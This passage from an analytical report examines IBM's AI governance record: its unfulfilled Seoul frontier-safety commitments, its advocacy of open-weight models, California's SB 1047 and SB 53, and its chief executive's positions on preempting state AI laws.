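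| IV. Set out what the company will do at a threshold, including when it will stop | Nothing |
| V. Keep improving these methods | Partly: feedback on Granite, safety research and work on standards |
| VI. Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Partly: governance structures and human oversight, but not who could stop a model |
| VII. Tell the public how the company is carrying out the commitments | General practices, and a claim of openness about Granite's data and training |
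| VIII. Explain how outsiders help assess risks and compliance | Many partners, but no account of any part they play in assessing IBM's models |

The two missing items are the core of the Seoul commitments. Without a threshold, no one, including IBM, can tell when a model has become too dangerous to release. The Granite guide may describe IBM's tests in more detail, but IBM's summary of it contains no threshold or rule for stopping.

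METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reached a similar judgement. Its index of company frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists IBM as having "summarized its existing AI governance practices" without publishing a framework for severe risks. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F and none better than a B-. Its press release does not give IBM's grade, but IBM could hardly have fulfilled every part without setting thresholds.

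IBM does not seem to have filled the gap since. In December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frontier safety policies, including ten from the original Seoul group but not IBM. IBM now presents its approach as a "Responsible Technology and Governance Framework" of principles, ethical "pillars" and tools for managing risk. The web page has no thresholds for severe risks either. Although IBM promised at Seoul that it would stop in an extreme case, on this page the two chairs of its Responsible Technology Board compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but allow the company to drive faster.

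A proper framework from IBM might not have been very good, since those of the leading companies are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of them and found that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every point would score only 54%, which was still three times the median. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The largest developers had also weakened important earlier commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

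These failings are a reason to doubt voluntary commitments in general, but they do not excuse IBM, because critics can point to a weak or lowered threshold only if the company published it.

### Does IBM build frontier models?

IBM could argue that the Seoul commitments do not apply to its models. AGORA's copy of the text limits every reference to AI models to frontier models, and IBM's Granite models do not match the most advanced ones. On a strict reading, the commitments did not require IBM to assess any of its models or keep their risks below a threshold.

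This is a good defence against the charge that IBM released a dangerous model in breach of its promise, but a weaker excuse for not publishing a framework. IBM knew what models it had when it signed, and if the commitments required nothing of a company in its position, its signature gave the public a false impression. IBM also didn't use this defence in February 2025. It could have stated in a sentence that none of its models met the definition, and explained what it would do if one came close. Instead it presented its ordinary governance as consistent with the commitments.

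Other companies did publish frameworks, including Cohere, which like IBM sells AI mainly to businesses. Cohere's framework deals with malicious software, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. METR counts it as a frontier safety policy but does not credit it with capability thresholds or conditions for halting development, so it falls well short of what the Seoul text asks for. METR has also drafted an example framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier. IBM's position is understandable given its models, but the company did not do what it had said it would.

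The defence does not apply to the White House commitments, because each company in IBM's group had agreed to compare every new model with the company's own best model.

### The European code and the Paris Call

IBM has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code tied to binding duties in the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before those duties took effect, that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. This resembles the safe harbour that IBM proposed in 2020.

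For IBM's present models, the code mainly requires technical documentation and a copyright policy. These duties apply to general-purpose models however customers use them, so in Europe IBM has accepted some rules on the technology itself. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". If IBM built such a model, it would have to do much of what it left undone after Seoul. The chapter would require it to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model had not reached.

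IBM did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security when governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026. The ten companies named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere but not IBM, which is also missing from the updated list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The frontier model developers that signed promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut down their models, even during training. They did not set a common limit on acceptable risk, and a French safety group said in Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that the declaration lacked teeth.

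IBM would not have needed frontier models to sign, since the signatories included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, and Synthesia, which makes AI video tools. But Google and Meta did not sign either, so IBM's absence is only weak evidence that it objected to the text.

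## Open models, state laws and IBM's position after Montgomery, 2023 to 2026

In his 2023 essay, Krishna asked governments to support open AI innovation instead of a licensing regime. That December, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI. According to the Alliance, its more than 50 founding members and collaborators included AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, NASA and CERN. IBM also releases its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including in products they sell.

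IBM has a commercial reason to favour open models. It does not depend on renting out access to the best model, and cheap models leave its clients with more to spend on its software and consulting. Its subsidiary Red Hat, also a founding member of the Alliance, sells support for open-source software. IBM also uses openness to promote its Granite models. In *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, Gauthier and Leist recommend them to banks, hospitals and public agencies because IBM develops them openly and an outside auditor has certified how it manages them.

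### The case for open models

IBM argues that open models increase competition, give more people access to AI, let outsiders find flaws, and help researchers share work on safety.

The claim about competition is plausible. Krishna has said that open models perform almost as well as frontier models at 10% to 25% of the cost per token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes), according to the French article *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %*. In November 2026 he predicted that open models would handle 80% of all tokens within three to five years, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens*. Both figures call for some caution because IBM gains if clients believe them.

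A client that does not need the best model can use a cheaper open one, which limits what closed developers can charge. Open weights do less to increase competition among the companies that build models. A start-up can adapt Meta's open Llama models for its own product but can't afford to train a competing model, and Meta is not one of the small developers that Krishna wanted to protect.

The claim that open models widen access is the easiest to accept. A hospital can run Granite on its own computers without sending patient records to IBM, and a university can study it without asking permission. Gauthier and Leist reported more than 30 million downloads, although one user can account for many of those.

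The argument about outside scrutiny comes from open-source software. The World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone*, a February 2024 article that promotes the AI Alliance, cites the Linux Foundation and argues that experts around the world can audit open systems and react faster to problems. The comparison is only partly right, because no one can find a fault in a model just by reading its billions of weights, the way a programmer can find a faulty line in source code. Outsiders can still test an open model as much as they like and examine its internal workings, which the developer of a closed model may not allow.

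IBM makes this easier than many developers do, because it also discloses its training data sources and methods. IBM reports in *Granite trust, safety and security* that it came first in a Stanford University transparency index. It also advertises Granite's "Class III" rating on a Linux Foundation openness scale. Class III is the lowest of the three classes, and a developer can earn it without releasing the training data itself.

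Open models are harder to fix. The operator of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but IBM can only publish a better version of Granite and cannot make anyone install it.

IBM has contributed to shared safety research by releasing ARES, a tool for attacking models to find their weaknesses, and Granite Guardian, a set of models that detect risky prompts and responses in any AI system. Both are useful, but they are a weaker argument for releasing powerful models, since a company could publish the same tools and keep its best weights private.

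### Weights that no one can recall

The main objection to open models is that a developer cannot recall a model after releasing it. A company that rents out access can ban a user, improve its filters or shut the model down. It can do none of this to a copy someone has already downloaded. That person can also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new examples.

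Fine-tuning can take very little data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) noted that OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On these figures, the original training used 65 million times as much text. The 13 trillion figure comes from a leak, and a change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous. But so few examples could plausibly be enough to remove a safeguard, because the fine-tuning only has to bring out an ability the model already has.

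The World Economic Forum article comes closest to a reply from IBM's side, arguing that "open does not mean ungoverned" and that not all AI should be open. IBM provides tools for governing Granite. A bank can run Granite Guardian alongside the model to catch harmful answers, and use IBM's cryptographic signatures to check that nobody has altered its copy. These tools only work for customers who want to use the model safely, since a criminal would leave Guardian out and ignore the signature.

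How serious this is depends on what the model can do. Granite is less capable than the most advanced models, and an attacker can probably download a stronger one for free, so IBM adds little to the danger by releasing it.

The objection is more of a problem for IBM's policy, because Krishna's tenet covers open models in general and sets no limit on their capabilities. Krishna says open models perform almost as well as frontier ones, so a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon appear in one that anyone can download. If some AI should not be open, as the World Economic Forum article accepts, someone has to decide where the limit is, and IBM has not proposed one.

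### California's SB 1047

California came close to setting a limit in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that someone had fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. In the June 2024 version, a developer had to:

1. write a safety protocol before training, with tests for severe risks and conditions for shutting the model down;
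2. protect the model from theft and be able to shut down every copy under its control;
3. assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure;
4. keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained;
5. from 2028, obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing the model.

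California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

The committee insisted that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". This was correct in that no official had to approve a model. But after 2027 a developer could not have released one without an auditor's certificate, so the audit requirement would have worked much like a licence from a private body. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that legislators made further changes in August, when they dropped a proposed state division for frontier models.

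Opponents used arguments IBM had been making since 2020. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". Meta said developers would be less likely to release open models for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

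The amendments addressed part of Meta's complaint. The shutdown duty no longer covered copies outside the developer's control, and researchers who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developers. The original developer still had to consider what modified copies could do, which is harder for a company that cannot ban users or update filters. But exempting open developers from considering modified copies would have removed the requirement where mistakes are hardest to correct.

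The AI Alliance raised concerns about SB 1047 in May 2024. Its members later backed a veto in a statement, arguing that the bill would unduly burden open-source development and make start-ups more dependent on closed systems. They supported "thoughtful AI regulation" but did not explain how it should treat an open model capable of a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

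IBM seems to have left the public argument to the Alliance. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote to legislators about SB 1047 themselves. IBM is not among the registered supporters or opponents listed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, from April 2024, or the Assembly committee's analysis from June. Those lists predate the August amendments, and a company can lobby without registering a position. The statement on the veto carries only the Alliance's name. IBM probably agreed with it, since IBM co-founded the Alliance and the Alliance issued it on behalf of its members, but a statement from IBM itself would be stronger evidence.

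The bill would have had little direct effect on IBM. Wiener said at the time that the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and Granite was not among the largest. IBM had more to lose indirectly, if Meta and others had stopped releasing large models that IBM and its clients could build on.

### The narrower law of 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the law filled a void left by Congress. According to the California Legislature, the law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also give that office confidential summaries of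 their risk assessments for models they use only internally.

SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047. Legislators also cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn the industry's voluntary commitments into law.

Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee did not list IBM among the main supporters or opponents, and IBM does not appear to have taken a public position. The law probably does not apply to IBM as long as Granite stays well behind the frontier. If it did, the safety document that IBM published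 after Seoul would be a poor basis for compliance because it sets no thresholds for severe risk.

### Who has spoken for IBM since Montgomery

Montgomery left IBM between the two California bills. On 13 May 2025, Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* reported that General Motors had hired her as chief privacy and trust officer, the title she had held at IBM. IBM confirmed that she had left but would not discuss whether it planned to replace her.

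Mike Harney now leads IBM's government and regulatory affairs team. He was chief of staff at the US Department of Commerce from 2021 to 2023 and then ran public affairs at CLEAR, a biometric identity company, according to The Conference Board's *Mike Harney*. He probably took over at IBM in 2025, because Montgomery was acting head of the office until shortly before she left. Jonathan Adashek, the chief global affairs officer, has a wider role covering public affairs, AI, open source, and IBM's brand and sports partnerships. IBM's *Jonathan H. Adashek* describes him leading an advertising campaign in 2025, so he probably took on global affairs that year or later.

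Neither man's biography mentions a role in deciding which AI systems IBM may build or sell. Montgomery did both jobs, so when she told Congress that companies should assess their own systems, she could describe how her board did it. Krishna has since made most of IBM's prominent statements on AI regulation.

### Krishna and the moratorium on state laws

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort in the Senate to stop states from enforcing AI laws for several years. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July. If it had passed, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53.

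In October 2025, Krishna said in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* that IBM had long wanted federal legislation and that he was "actually sorry" the moratorium had failed. When the reporters asked which AI rules the federal government should impose, he named none and said that existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could already stop people who deliberately misused AI.

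Montgomery had also wanted federal law to override state laws, but in exchange for new national duties on companies. The moratorium included no such duties, and it would have removed state protections with no guarantee that Congress would later replace them.

Krishna's examples also leave out much of what Montgomery had worried about. Fraud law applies to people who intend to deceive, so it would not cover a bank whose credit model turns down qualified applicants because of a fault in the data. Anti-discrimination law may help those applicants, but only if they suspect what happened. Montgomery's impact assessments would have required the bank to look for the fault before using the model.

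Axios edited and condensed the interview, and one answer may not represent the whole of IBM's policy. In August 2026, IBM's lobbying page, *Government and Regulatory Affairs*, was closer to Montgomery's position. It called for rules on bias, transparency in automated decisions, regular audits of algorithms and public reports on their effects. Parts of the page date from 2024, however, so the similarity may only mean that IBM had not updated it.

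| Question | Montgomery in 2023 | Krishna and IBM in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What should rules apply to? | Uses of AI, according to risk | Uses of AI, through the regulators of each industry |
| Which new duties should companies have? | Impact assessments, disclosure and a lead ethics official | None in Krishna's interview; audits and public reports on IBM's policy page |
| What should happen to state laws? | A federal AI law should override them | Krishna supported a moratorium without a federal AI law to replace them |
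| Should individuals be able to sue? | Not under a new AI law | Not under a national privacy law, according to the policy page |
| Should government check models before release? | Not among her proposals, and IBM later rejected licences | Krishna accepts quick security reviews |

The central idea of precision regulation has not changed. In the first half of 2026, Krishna told Fox Business that banking regulators had never treated AI as a different technology and "were always going to regulate the use case of it", and that the same was true in healthcare and telecoms. He wanted a "Goldilocks" amount of regulation, neither too much nor too little. Montgomery had made the same case for existing regulators, but had also asked Congress to give them more money, expertise and rules to enforce.

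Politics may explain some of the difference. Montgomery answered senators who wanted to regulate AI, while Krishna spoke under an administration that mostly did not. Krishna told Axios that he always wanted IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, in the room for important decisions. Cohn had been President Trump's chief economic adviser. Companies often lobby for what they think they can get, so IBM may still be willing to accept the duties Montgomery proposed.

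Congress's debate over state AI laws has given IBM chances to state its position. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that by late November the Computer & Communications Industry Association was leading the industry's campaign for a single national set of AI rules. Congress was also considering a federal floor, which would set minimum rules and let states go further.

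IBM does not seem to have published a view on the draft or on a floor. Its executives' remarks that autumn were about India. In October, Sandip Patel, who runs IBM's business there, praised the country for regulating AI without stifling innovation and called AI governance "very, very critical", according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). Krishna was blunter in November, telling IANS in *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026) that India was right to avoid over-regulation, which had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all". Five years earlier, IBM had supported the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act.
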